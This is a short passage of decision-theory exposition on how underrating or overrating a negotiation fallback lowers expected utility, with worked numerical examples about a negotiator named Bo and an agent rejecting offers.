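Underrating the fallback reduces expected utility as much as overrating it by the same amount. But Bo, with only three possible offers, can lose more. If Bo counts on a freezer meal that isn't there and so proposes sushi instead of fast food, Bo's expected utility falls by a third, from 0.27 to 0.18.

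The same error also makes the agent reject offers it should accept. If it values its fallback at 0.5 when the fallback is worth only 0.2 on average, it will turn down a final offer worth 0.4. If the other side's final offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, this mistake reduces the agent's average payoff by 0.045, twice the loss from asking for too much.
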